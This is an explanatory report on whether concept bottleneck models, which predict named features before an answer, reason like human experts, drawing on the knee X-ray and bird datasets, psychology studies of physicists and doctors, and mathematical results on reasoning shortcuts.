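# Do models that learn human-understandable concepts reason like domain experts?

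## What a concept bottleneck is and what is claimed for it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. Given an X-ray, for example, it first predicts a short list of features that people can name, such as "bone spurs" or "joint space narrowing". It then uses only that list to predict how severe the patient's arthritis is. A CBM has one layer in which every number represents a named feature, whereas the internal numbers of an ordinary neural network have no particular meaning to a person. A user can read that layer, or overwrite one of its numbers and see how the answer changes.

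The model's concepts are features that a person can name and check for in the input, such as a bird's curved beak.

By 2009 researchers were recognising faces and animals from named attributes, but networks that learn the whole path from pixels to answer soon overtook these methods in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by showing that a modern network with a concept layer could come close to the accuracy of one without it, and sometimes exceed it. The literature has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a hundred or so works, of which two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Most of them deal with images, though Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a similar layer inside a language model.

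The strongest claim for these models, made largely in medicine, is that a model that must reach its answer through a specialist's concepts will reason from principles, as the specialist does, rather than from whatever correlates with the answer in its training data. The architecture guarantees much less than this.

### One knee X-ray, from pixels to grade

Here x is the input, c is the true values of the concepts, and y is the true answer. A CBM applies two functions in sequence, ŷ = f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the input into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f turns those scores into the predicted answer ŷ.

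Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis* (Alarcón Perico, Camacho Uribe and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a version of the scale in which grade 2 means definite bone spurs with possible narrowing of the joint space. Grade 3 means moderate spurs, definite narrowing and some sclerosis (hardened bone beneath the cartilage). Grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and definite deformity of the bone ends.

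Suppose a knee has definite narrowing on the inner side, moderate spurs on the inner edges of both the thigh bone and the shin bone, some sclerosis of the shin bone, and none of these signs on the outer side. A radiologist would probably call it a grade 3. In the model that Koh and colleagues built, a standard image network, trained first on everyday photographs and then on knee X-rays, reduces the 512 by 512 pixel X-ray to ten numbers. Five describe the inner side of the joint (one for narrowing, and for each bone one for spurs and one for sclerosis), and the other five describe the outer side. For this knee, four of the inner scores are high and the remaining six scores are low. A small three-layer network, which never receives the image, turns the ten numbers into a single grade, perhaps 1.9. Koh and colleagues use a shortened scale of 0 to 3, on which a Kellgren-Lawrence 3 counts as 2,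 so the model's grade is about right. If the radiologist sees that one of the "spurs" is an artefact of the image, she can set that score to its normal value, and the small network computes a new grade.

The function f learns its rule from the training data, and the rule it is supposed to match is rather loose. Kellgren and Lawrence never specified which signs go with which grade, as Alarcón Perico and colleagues point out, and a later review found at least five descriptions of the scale in use.

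### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example must include an input, its concept values and its answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting f and g to these examples.

The independent scheme trains the two parts separately. The concept predictor g learns to predict the annotated concepts from the images, and the label predictor f learns to predict the label from those annotations. At test time, f receives g's predictions instead of the annotations it was trained on.

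The sequential scheme fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f on g's predictions, so f can adjust to g's systematic errors.

The joint scheme fits both at once, by minimising a single sum over the training examples i and the concepts j:

Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ · Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

Here L_Y is the penalty for a wrong answer, L_C is the penalty for a wrong concept value, and the weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to an error in the answer. As λ goes to zero, the concept term disappears and leaves a standard network with an unusually narrow layer. As λ goes to infinity, the answer loses all influence over the concept scores, which amounts to the sequential scheme. In between, errors in the answer propagate back through f into g and shift the concept scores towards values that improve the answer. Koh and colleagues present this as a refinement of the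 concepts, but it can also make a score a less accurate measure of the concept it is named after. When they set λ to 0.01 on the knee X-rays, the scores no longer lined up well with the true concepts.

For their main results they chose the λ that gave the best answers while concept accuracy stayed high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for a second task, naming bird species. The two values can't be compared directly because the penalty is squared error for grades and classification loss for species.

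In the sequential and joint versions of the bird models, f receives the raw score for "black wing" before it is rounded to a yes or no. One "yes" may therefore arrive as 2.1 and another as 7.4, but a person reading the concept layer sees "yes" in both cases.

### Two datasets and their labels

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 data points, each one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. Radiologists gave each knee an overall grade, and the data include 18 further signs. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of these signs because they were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, which left too few positive cases for the network to learn from. The other ten became the concepts. One of the dropped signs was attrition, the wearing away of bone, which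 sounds close to the "bone-end deformity" of the upper grades, so the ten concepts probably do not cover the whole scale.

The Initiative recorded joint space narrowing for everybody, but it recorded the other signs only for people who had a knee at grade 2 or above at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and filled in zeros, so "no bone spurs" on those X-rays is an assumption based on the grade. For part of the data, then, the grade determined the concept labels, although the model is supposed to predict the grade from the concepts. Filling in zeros also made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their concepts, which is why Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

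The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 pictures of 200 species and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. CUB became the usual visual test for CBMs. A single crowdworker, not a birder, supplied each annotation, and workers differed on details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. To reduce these inconsistencies, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species share.

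These labels are class-level, meaning that all images of a class share them. The knee labels are instance-level, so two knees of the same grade can differ in their signs. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is an approximation, since parts of a bird can be hidden and birds of the same species differ by sex and age. A drab female of a species whose photographs mostly show bright males is labelled with the male's colours. More important for this report, the species determines all 112 concept labels. A network could recognise a crow by its silhouette or the background, then output the crow's 112 values and score perfectly on every concept.

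### The first results

Task accuracy is how often the final answers match their annotations, and concept accuracy is the same for the concepts. The figures that Koh and colleagues reported in 2020, as errors on held-out data, were these:

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
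| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

RMSE (root mean square error) measures the typical size of a model's errors. For the knee grade, it is given in points on the 0 to 3 scale. The standard network doesn't predict concepts, so its last two entries come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concepts from the network's internal values.

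On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance. The joint and sequential CBMs did slightly better than the standard network, and the sequential one matched it with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the independent and sequential CBMs were more than six percentage points less accurate than the standard network, and the joint CBM closed most of that gap. Errors in predicting the knee concepts are measured in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. An error of 0.53 is a real improvement on that but still imprecise. In the bird data, absent attributes far outnumber present ones, which makes a low error rate easier to achieve. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reported absences, was 0.92 for the CBMs and 0.77 for the probe.

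These results are from the field's beginnings and no longer describe it. Many later models take their concepts from a language model or from inside an existing network, so nobody has to annotate them. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* reported one such method in March 2026. The method extracts concepts from a trained network, has a language model name them, and limits each prediction to five. It did better than rival CBMs on birds and skin lesions, but its lead author, Antonio De Santis, said that black-box models still outperform it.

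### What developers say the models do

Koh and colleagues claimed less than many of their successors. They wanted practitioners to be able to reason about the model in familiar terms, so the reasoning they described is done by the practitioner. They also wrote that their models "do not require c to cause y". They gave the example of swelling, which might closely track the arthritis grade without causing osteoarthritis. Inducing swelling in a patient would not give her the disease, but a CBM can still use it as a predictor, and correcting the swelling score by hand can still improve the prediction. They edit concepts to study what happens inside the model, not to predict what would happen in a knee. A footnote adds that if the validation data are skewed, "models that learn spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy".

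Later developers claim more, and they mean different things by expert-like reasoning. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) take reasoning like a doctor to mean using the right factors in the right direction. Their model, KnoBo, uses concepts that a language model draws from textbooks and research abstracts and phrases as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?". The language model also specifies whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, and training penalises weights that depart from those signs. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* says that this will "constrain it to reason with clinically relevant factors", and that it pushes models towards "diagnostic rules similar to those doctors use rather than relying on spurious correlations". The paper supports these claims with tests on data in which the training correlations reverse, which are better evidence than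 the model's design.

Other papers focus on the form of the inference. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) reverses the usual direction by treating the disease as the cause of the findings, as a clinician would, and describes this as closer to "real clinical diagnostic reasoning". *ReCAP* (2026) focuses on the order in which a model queries concepts. It belongs to a line of work in which the model queries one concept at a time and stops when it has enough information. The paper notes that most of these methods choose their queries as if the concept predictor never made mistakes.

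The weakest use of the word is in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026). In it, a separate language model writes a step-by-step rationale that "remains anchored to verifiable clinical knowledge". That model's prompt already contains the diagnosis, the concept scores and the guideline, so the rationale cannot have produced the diagnosis.

Some researchers in the field are sceptical too. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that concept-based models, like opaque ones, "fail to account for the true causal mechanisms" behind the data. *AnyBottle* (2026) fits a bottleneck to imitate an existing network, but warns that a faithful imitation may reproduce that network's shortcuts instead of exposing them. De Santis told MIT News that a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

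### Three conditions

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several well-known ones from medical imaging. A chest drain predicts a collapsed lung because doctors use drains to treat the condition. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. A model that relies on the drain will do well on patients already being treated and badly on those who have just arrived, who need the diagnosis most.

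In this report, a principle is a relation that continues to hold when the circumstances that produced the training data change. The relation need not be causal. For example, bone spurs raise the Kellgren-Lawrence grade because the scale counts them, and that convention holds in any hospital that uses the same version of the scale. A relation can also hold under some changes but not others. It may still hold after a change of scanner but fail under a new treatment.

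With these terms, the strong claim splits into three conditions.

1. **Grounding.** Each concept score depends on the evidence that a person would use to recognise the concept. The score for joint space narrowing responds to the gap between the bones, and not to the lettering in the corner of the film.
2. **Dependence on the concepts alone.** The answer uses the values of the concepts and nothing else about the input.
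3. **A principle for a rule.** The relation that f has learned, from concepts to answer, is a principle in the sense just given.

A model can meet some of these and fail the rest. The swelling model may detect swelling correctly and use nothing else, but its rule will still fail when a drug reduces swelling without otherwise affecting the joint. A bird model may have a sound rule for identifying species from plumage but infer the plumage from the image background.

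The architecture makes the answer depend on the image only through k numbers, but this does not guarantee the second condition. A number can carry more information than the value of the concept it is named after, a problem called leakage, and some variants add a bypass, a route from input to answer around the visible scores. Knab and colleagues also note that the design assumes the input holds no further information about the answer once the concepts are known. This property, called completeness, depends on the concept set and the task, and training cannot create it. Where it fails, they note, information about the answer is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it.

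Whether human specialists meet these conditions is a question for psychology, and the answer is not obviously yes.

### Why accuracy tests none of them

Accuracy is an average over test examples, which usually come from the same source as the training examples. Two models that give the same answers on data from that source have the same accuracy, even if they reach those answers differently or would give different answers on other data. All three conditions are about how a model reaches its answers and what it would do on data from other sources.

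*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is given two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. It is meant to learn the digits as concepts and addition as the rule. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0 for even-even and odd-odd pairs and 1 for odd-even pairs, so the model has perfect accuracy in training without learning the digits or addition. On even-odd pairs it computes 0 minus 1 and is wrong every time.

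That model was trained without concept labels. With them, it would have to recognise the digits properly, which is the best argument for the annotated kind of CBM. But concept labels would not help it learn the rule. Even if the label predictor received perfect digits, its training data would still contain no even-odd pairs, and many rules fit the three kinds of pair it does contain. Bortolotti and colleagues count correct concepts with wrong inference as a separate failure, and in their experiments the wrong rule was often much simpler than the true one.

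High concept accuracy does not establish grounding either. It measures agreement with the labels, which may be predictable from something other than the concept. On CUB, the labels can be predicted from the species, and for many of the OAI knees, the zero labels follow from the grade.

The 2020 figures leave open whether the predicted species depends on the concepts alone. The joint bird model named the species correctly 4.4 percentage points more often than the sequential one, though its concept accuracy was almost the same, 96.9% against 96.6%. Slightly better concepts may account for part of the difference, and so may a label predictor that fits them better. The rest could come from information about the species that the joint model encoded in the raw concept scores, which a reader who sees only yes or no for each concept would miss. The figures in the table are not enough to separate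 these explanations.

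## How human experts reason, according to psychology

For decades, psychologists have studied how experts reason, usually by giving experts and beginners the same task, or by changing a detail that should not matter and checking whether the judgment changes. The idea that experts reason from principles fits the results fairly well in physics but less well in medicine.

### Physicists and the law behind a problem

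The classic evidence that experts attend to principles while beginners attend to appearances comes from Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems on cards into piles, without using pencil and paper, according to how they would solve them.

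The undergraduates and the doctoral students both made about eight and a half piles on average, but they grouped the problems differently. The undergraduates put together problems that had blocks on an inclined plane, or that had something rotating in them. The doctoral students put together problems that could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the problems shared no objects or keywords. The doctoral students also took longer, 45 seconds per problem against 30, possibly because they had to work further into each problem to find the law.

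For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which problems with the same objects could involve different laws, and problems with different objects could involve the same law. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them by surface features. He put two problems under "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although the main principle in both is conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one problem by the governing law. A fourth-year undergraduate fell in between. He recognised force problems but separated those with springs from those with pulleys or inclined planes.

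This crossed design is the most useful part of the work for anyone who wants to test a model, because someone who sorts by objects and someone who sorts by laws can produce the same piles unless the researcher varies objects and laws separately. The evidence is thin, since the second study describes only one person at each level. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the task in three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and report findings that contrast with those of 1981. The difference between the groups may be less sharp than it appeared in 1981, with only eight people in each group.

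Psychologists also disagree about what beginners lack. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler point out in *Choosing the right solution approach* (2011) that novices may know the types of problem well and still fail to recognize which type they are facing, because they have not worked out the situation in enough detail. In a CBM, that would be a failure of the concept predictor rather than the label predictor.

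Chi and colleagues also asked two physicists and two good students to think aloud about how they would approach each problem. The students named things in the text, such as friction or a spring. The physicists named features they had to infer, such as "a before and after situation" or "no external forces", which Chi and colleagues call second-order features. In a separate test, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. Both groups started from much the same words, but the experts inferred more from them.

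So a concept can be understandable and still reflect how a beginner sees the subject. A CBM for physics problems with the concepts "spring", "pulley" and "inclined plane" would be easy to annotate and read, but it would have the undergraduates' vocabulary. The bird attributes in CUB may have a similar weakness, because crowdworkers rather than birders supplied them.

The physicists also worked in a different order from a CBM. One named her first candidate law after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem. When she read that a block falls from a height, she thought of conservation of energy. She then looked for what that law requires, a definite end state and no loss to friction, and settled on it when she reached the maximum compression of a spring. (A student given the same problem wrote one equation for gravity and one for the spring and set the two forces equal, which gives the point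 where they balance, not the maximum compression.) Her early guess determined which features she looked for, whereas a standard CBM scores all its concepts before it computes any answer. CBM variants that query one concept at a time come closer to what she did.

### Doctors and the cases they remember

Diagnosis seems to match the two steps better. *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) describes a common view of medical expertise called "independent cues". On this view, people become experts mainly by learning which signs characterise a disease and which best tell diseases apart. A CBM has the same structure, with one part that finds the signs and another that weighs them.

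Norman, Brooks and others at McMaster University in Canada spent years collecting evidence against that view. In Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, medical residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders after seeing some earlier cases. Some of the new cases looked like an earlier case of the same disease, while others shared only the disease. The earlier cases helped more with the look-alikes. If they had only reminded the doctors of the disease and its signs, they should have helped equally with both. The correct diagnosis was always among the options, so the doctors were not simply failing to think of its name.

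The effect was still present after two weeks. It was about as large when the doctors had to argue for several alternative diagnoses before choosing as when they gave a quick first impression, which suggests that similarity matters even when doctors are not in a hurry. The participants were not dermatologists, so the experiments apply most directly to doctors who see skin disease as one part of their work.

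Norman and Brooks, in *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, estimate that similarity to a particular earlier case explains about 30% of dermatological diagnosis, so rules could still explain much of the rest. They also report that residents, general practitioners and dermatologists all made about 40% of their errors on typical slides. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) take this pattern as evidence against any theory that defines expertise as mastery of complex rules. They argue that rules describe typical cases best, so mastering them should eliminate errors on typical cases first and leave errors on unusual ones. They suggest instead that experts recognise patterns quickly and sometimes confuse a new case with a similar old one. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since lapses of attention could also produce errors on typical slides.

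Cases and rules are hard to separate even in teaching. In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) taught people rules for diagnosing skin conditions and found that the choice of examples substantially affected later accuracy. A learner's understanding of "a scaly patch with a clear edge" seems to include how the patches in the lesson looked.

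### What dermatologists notice about a mole

Medical schools teach students to recognise melanoma by the ABCD criteria (asymmetry, irregular border, uneven colour and diameter), which would serve as a CBM's concept list. *First prospective study of the recognition process of melanoma in dermatological practice* (Gachon et al., 2005) asked 135 dermatologists to record their immediate perceptions and intuitive opinion of 4,036 moles and melanomas that surgeons then removed. The study looked for the perceptions that best explained each opinion and best predicted the final diagnosis.

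The lesion's overall pattern and how much it differed from the patient's other moles, which dermatologists call the ugly duckling sign, best explained the opinions. Those two perceptions, plus knowing that the lesion had recently changed, accounted for the dermatologists' ability to tell moles from melanomas. The ABCD criteria, separately or combined, did not seem to play a major role. However, the study covers only lesions chosen for removal. If doctors had used the criteria to choose them, most of the lesions would have met some of the criteria, which would then have explained less of the variation in opinions.

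A later experiment measured how much it helps to compare a mole with the patient's other moles. Gaudy-Marqueste, Wazaefi and colleagues (2017), in *Ugly Duckling Sign as a Major Factor of Efficiency in Melanoma Detection*, showed nine senior dermatologists 2,089 images of moles from 80 patients, including seven melanomas. In one session, the dermatologists saw all of a patient's moles together and picked out any that did not belong. A year later, they saw the same images one by one, in random order, and marked those they would biopsy. All nine caught all seven melanomas in both sessions, but when they judged the moles singly, they also marked nearly 300 lesions on average. Had they biopsied only the lesions that both looked suspicious and stood out from the patient's other moles, they would have cut the number of biopsies by a factor of 6.9.

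That factor rests on an assumed rule for combining the two judgments, and on only seven melanomas. People without clinical training can also spot the odd mole. In an earlier study that MDedge reported, they picked out 85% of melanomas this way, against 100% for the experts, though there were only five melanomas to find. Still, the seven-melanoma experiment identifies information that is easy to name and check, namely whether a mole differs from its neighbours. A CBM cannot use that information if its input is a photograph of one lesion.

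### A quarter of a second with a mammogram

Some of the cues specialists use may have no name. In *The Gist of the Abnormal*, Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013) showed mammograms to 55 radiologists and images of cervical cells to 38 cytologists, each for a quarter of a second to two seconds. Half the images were abnormal, mostly in subtle ways. The experts rated how abnormal each image seemed, and then all the cytologists and 15 of the radiologists tried to mark where the abnormality was.

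Psychologists measure this kind of performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a person tells the two kinds of image apart more reliably. From a glimpse, the radiologists scored about 1 and the cytologists about 1.2, while untrained people scored close to 0. Expert radiologists reading at their normal pace do much better, reaching 2.5 to 3. The experts who saw only a glimpse also could not say where the abnormality was, placing about 15% of their marks correctly, which is no better than chance.

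Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, then looked for the source of the impression. Radiologists did better than chance even when they saw only the patient's other breast, which had no visible lesion. They also did slightly better than chance on small patches of tissue away from the lesion. The effect did not depend on a difference between the two breasts, and there was no sign that the radiologists were relying on breast density. Evans and colleagues suggest that experts may have learned some statistical property of the fine texture throughout the tissue. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, report that radiologists responded similarly to earlier mammograms of women who later developed the disease.

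Researchers dispute the size and nature of the effect. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* cites an experiment in which radiologists needed only a quarter of a second to detect and locate a mass, which suggests that the first impression may be very fast recognition of a lesion. But that would not explain the results from the opposite breast. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same half-second images on two occasions. None reached the usual threshold for good consistency between their two sets of ratings, and they agreed poorly with each other.

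If the texture signal is real, then radiologists partly rely on a correlation that nobody has put into words, which CBM developers say their models avoid. The correlation might be sound, if cancer or the conditions that precede it change the whole breast. It might also depend on the kind of machine that took the image. Evans and colleagues did not test for that, so their experiments don't show whether the signal is a principle or a shortcut.

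### When experts work it through

Doctors may still reason from signs to a conclusion, and Sílvia Mamede of Erasmus University Rotterdam and her colleagues showed that they can misdiagnose patients when they don't. In their experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, residents worked through some cases and then had to diagnose eight new ones as quickly and accurately as they could. Four of the eight had signs resembling those of diseases from the first round. Second-year residents tended to give the earlier diagnosis for these four, and scored 1.55 out of 4.

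The residents then went back over the four cases. They listed the findings for and against their first diagnosis, the findings they would have expected but did not see, and the alternative diagnoses. According to HealthDay's *Availability Bias Has Role in Residents' Medical Errors*, this reflection may counteract the bias and improve accuracy in first-year and second-year residents. Resemblance to earlier cases had misled these residents, although it helped the doctors in the skin experiments. Checking a diagnosis against explicit features can therefore correct errors caused by a misleading resemblance, which is the best psychological argument for building a model around such features.

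Several psychologists therefore defend mixed accounts, in which doctors use both routes. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2011) found that people diagnosed most accurately when they went by similarity first and then applied the rules. Starting with the rules seemed to suppress the later use of similarity. An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that the best mix depends on experience. The 12 medical students, who had not yet begun clinical work, improved by relying on similarity, whereas residents improved by being analytic. Participants in both studies were far less experienced than senior specialists.

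In *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning by Experts, Intermediates and Novices*, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992) asked people at different stages of medical training to think aloud about a clinical case. Experienced doctors mentioned less biology than students in the middle of their training, but could supply it when asked to explain the case afterwards. Boshuizen and Schmidt concluded that, with practice, doctors condense chains of biological steps into short clinical patterns. For example, a student may trace an infection through the immune response to a drop in blood pressure, while an experienced doctor recognizes the whole sequence as sepsis.

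On this account, an expert's quick judgment still rests on principles, which the expert can reason through step by step if a case does not fit the pattern. A label predictor that goes straight from signs to diagnosis resembles that quick judgment, but it learned the link from labelled examples, so it has no chain of causes to reason through.

### How far to trust an expert's reasons

Developers usually take a CBM's concepts from interviews, guidelines or textbooks in which specialists say what they look for, so it matters whether specialists know what they actually look for.

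*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often have no access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when asked for a reason, they offer a plausible theory of what would lead someone to judge that way. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

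In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that the reliability of verbal reports depends on what people report and when. Someone who thinks aloud during a task can report fairly reliably what she is attending to. If she explains herself afterwards, or describes steps she never attended to, she has to fill in the gaps. By this standard, the physicists' running commentary on the falling block is decent evidence, but a radiologist's explanation of a half-second impression would be much weaker evidence.

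Experiments in diagnosis support the worry that people's explanations can leave out what influenced their judgment. Young, Brooks and Norman (2011) taught people diagnostic rules and then gave them new cases in which some details of the patient's identity were familiar from an earlier case. These medically irrelevant details made participants more likely to favour the earlier diagnosis. Participants also reported more clinically relevant symptoms in support of that diagnosis than in support of an equally plausible one. They remembered the rules and gave medically relevant reasons, but left out the familiar details that had influenced them.

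Expecting a diagnosis can also affect which features people see on an X-ray. Norman and Brooks report that when researchers attached a history suggesting disease to an X-ray, readers saw about 50% more features on it, on both normal and abnormal films. The readers may have been doing much the same as a bird model that identifies a crow first and then predicts black wings.

If the specialists who annotate concepts in the training data already know or suspect the diagnosis, their labels will partly reflect it.

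### The same process or the same competence

"Reasons like an expert" can therefore mean that a model follows the same process as a specialist, forming similar intermediate judgments in a similar order. It can also mean that the model has the same competence, so that it gets right the cases the specialist gets right, including when circumstances change. In the physics study, the change was a new question about the same objects. In medicine, it might be a new scanner or an unusual presentation of a familiar disease.

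A model can match an expert's competence without reasoning like the expert, just as a pocket calculator matches a good accountant's arithmetic by a different process. Copying a person's reasoning doesn't guarantee competence either. A model that faithfully copied a medical resident's process, including the tendency to be swayed by recent cases, would also copy the resident's mistakes. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool has good reason to want competence but little reason to want such a copy.

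A CBM's two steps, from named signs to a verdict, resemble the justification in a textbook or clinical report. A dermatologist who has decided to remove a mole because it looks wrong beside the others may well write "asymmetric, irregular border" in the notes. The notes are useful because a colleague can check them against the mole. But they may leave out what made her decide, and writing them takes less skill than diagnosing the mole correctly. A student can recite the ABCD criteria and still miss melanomas. The format of a CBM's list alone is therefore no evidence that the model shares the dermatologist's process or her competence.

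Specialists do not always meet the three conditions in the previous section either. A radiologist who finds more signs because the patient's history suggests a disease fails the first, grounding. A dermatologist who judges a mole by its general look fails the second, since she uses more than the listed features. Both may still be very good at their jobs. A CBM needs to meet these two conditions because people are supposed to be able to read its concept scores and take them as the actual basis of its answer. The third condition, that the rule from concepts to answer is a principle, bears most directly on competence because it concerns what happens when the cases change.

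## What mathematical arguments show about learning principles through concepts

A CBM differs from an ordinary network mainly in its concept labels, so the hope that it will learn principles depends on how much those labels constrain what it learns. Mathematical arguments show that, in simplified cases, several very different models often fit the same concept labels equally well, although good concepts can also make a true relation much quicker to learn.

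### Two signs that always appear together

Suppose a developer trains a concept predictor on 100 knee X-rays. Fifty show both bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and fifty show neither. A radiologist has labelled both signs correctly on every X-ray. The predictor learns to measure the gap between the bones and uses that measurement to predict both signs. It scores 100% on both concepts without having learned to recognise bone spurs.

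The developer then collects 100 new films, 20 of which show just one of the two signs. The bone spur score is wrong on all 20, because it is low when the knee has only spurs and high when it has only narrowing. Accuracy on bone spurs drops to 80%, while accuracy on narrowing stays at 100%.

The argument behind the example has three premises:

1. The concept penalty in training depends only on what a detector outputs for the training inputs.
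2. If two signs always occur together in those inputs, a detector for one sign gives the same outputs as a detector for the other.
3. The two detectors can still give different outputs for other inputs.

The labels therefore cannot determine which detector the model learns. That must depend on something else, such as which sign the network picks up more easily. Testing the model on more films from the same source won't reveal which detector it learned if the signs always occur together in those films too.

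The second premise is questionable because two signs rarely coincide perfectly in real data. The narrowing-only detector misjudges bone spurs on any training film that shows only one sign, but a few such errors may not matter much. If 10 of 1,000 training films show only one sign, the detector is still 99% accurate on bone spurs, which would satisfy many developers.

### How varied the labelled data must be

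One way to measure the problem is to count the wrong models that fit the data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) considers every possible map from the true concept values to the values a model reports, and counts those that make no errors in training.

The two signs in the knee example can combine in four ways, and the training films cover two of them. The labels determine the model's correct output for those two. For each of the other two, the model could output any of the four combinations, so 4 × 4 = 16 maps fit every label. One is correct, and the narrowing-only detector is among the other 15.

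Marconato and colleagues prove that only the correct map remains possible if the data contain every combination of concept values and people have labelled every concept in each combination. They assume unlimited data from one source. They also assume that each image fully determines its concept values, which is false if the angle of the X-ray hides a spur. The count includes only detectors that treat all images with the same signs alike, so it excludes a detector that responds to the make of scanner.

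The requirement that the data contain every combination of concepts quickly becomes impossible to meet as concepts are added. Ten yes-or-no signs have 1,024 combinations, and the 112 bird attributes have about 5 × 10³³. CUB gives every image of a species the same labels, so the bird data contain at most 200 of these combinations, one per species. The labels alone therefore could not have prevented bird models from misreading their concepts, though it would take tests on the images to show whether they do.

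Restricting the architecture greatly reduces the demand on the training data. If each reported concept can depend only on its own true value, a property called disentanglement, then the 100 training films are enough. They include knees with and without spurs, and narrowing cannot affect the spur detector's output. With handwritten digits, a developer can come close to disentanglement by cropping each digit and running the same network on each crop. This is much harder with a knee, because the spurs sit at the edges of the joint space. Grounding also means making the spur score depend on spurs alone, so in this case the developer would be assuming what the labels were supposed to achieve.

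### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some concept-based models train with few or no concept labels and learn their concepts only from whether the final answer is right. These models are prone to reasoning shortcuts, in which wrong concepts yield right answers. Marconato and colleagues study these shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models, where people first write the rule that maps concepts to answers and the model then learns only the concepts.

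Suppose a clinic orders a second scan when a patient has exactly one of two signs, A and B. Logicians write this rule as A XOR B. A model that inverts both signs orders the same scans as a model that reads them correctly:

| True A | True B | Second scan? | Reported A | Reported B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
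| yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The model gets every scan right even though it misidentifies every sign. The table already contains all four combinations, so adding more patients would not help. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, which are changes to the concepts that leave the rule satisfied.

Models learn these shortcuts in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on all the combinations in a three-concept version of XOR, and collected 30 near-perfect models of each kind. Every model had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, with every pair in the training data, between 83% and 100% of the models learned one. No models learned a shortcut when the researchers forced the concepts to be disentangled.

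They also give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A model that reports pedestrians as red lights will still stop the car every time it should. But if an engineer reuses the model's concepts in an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians either.

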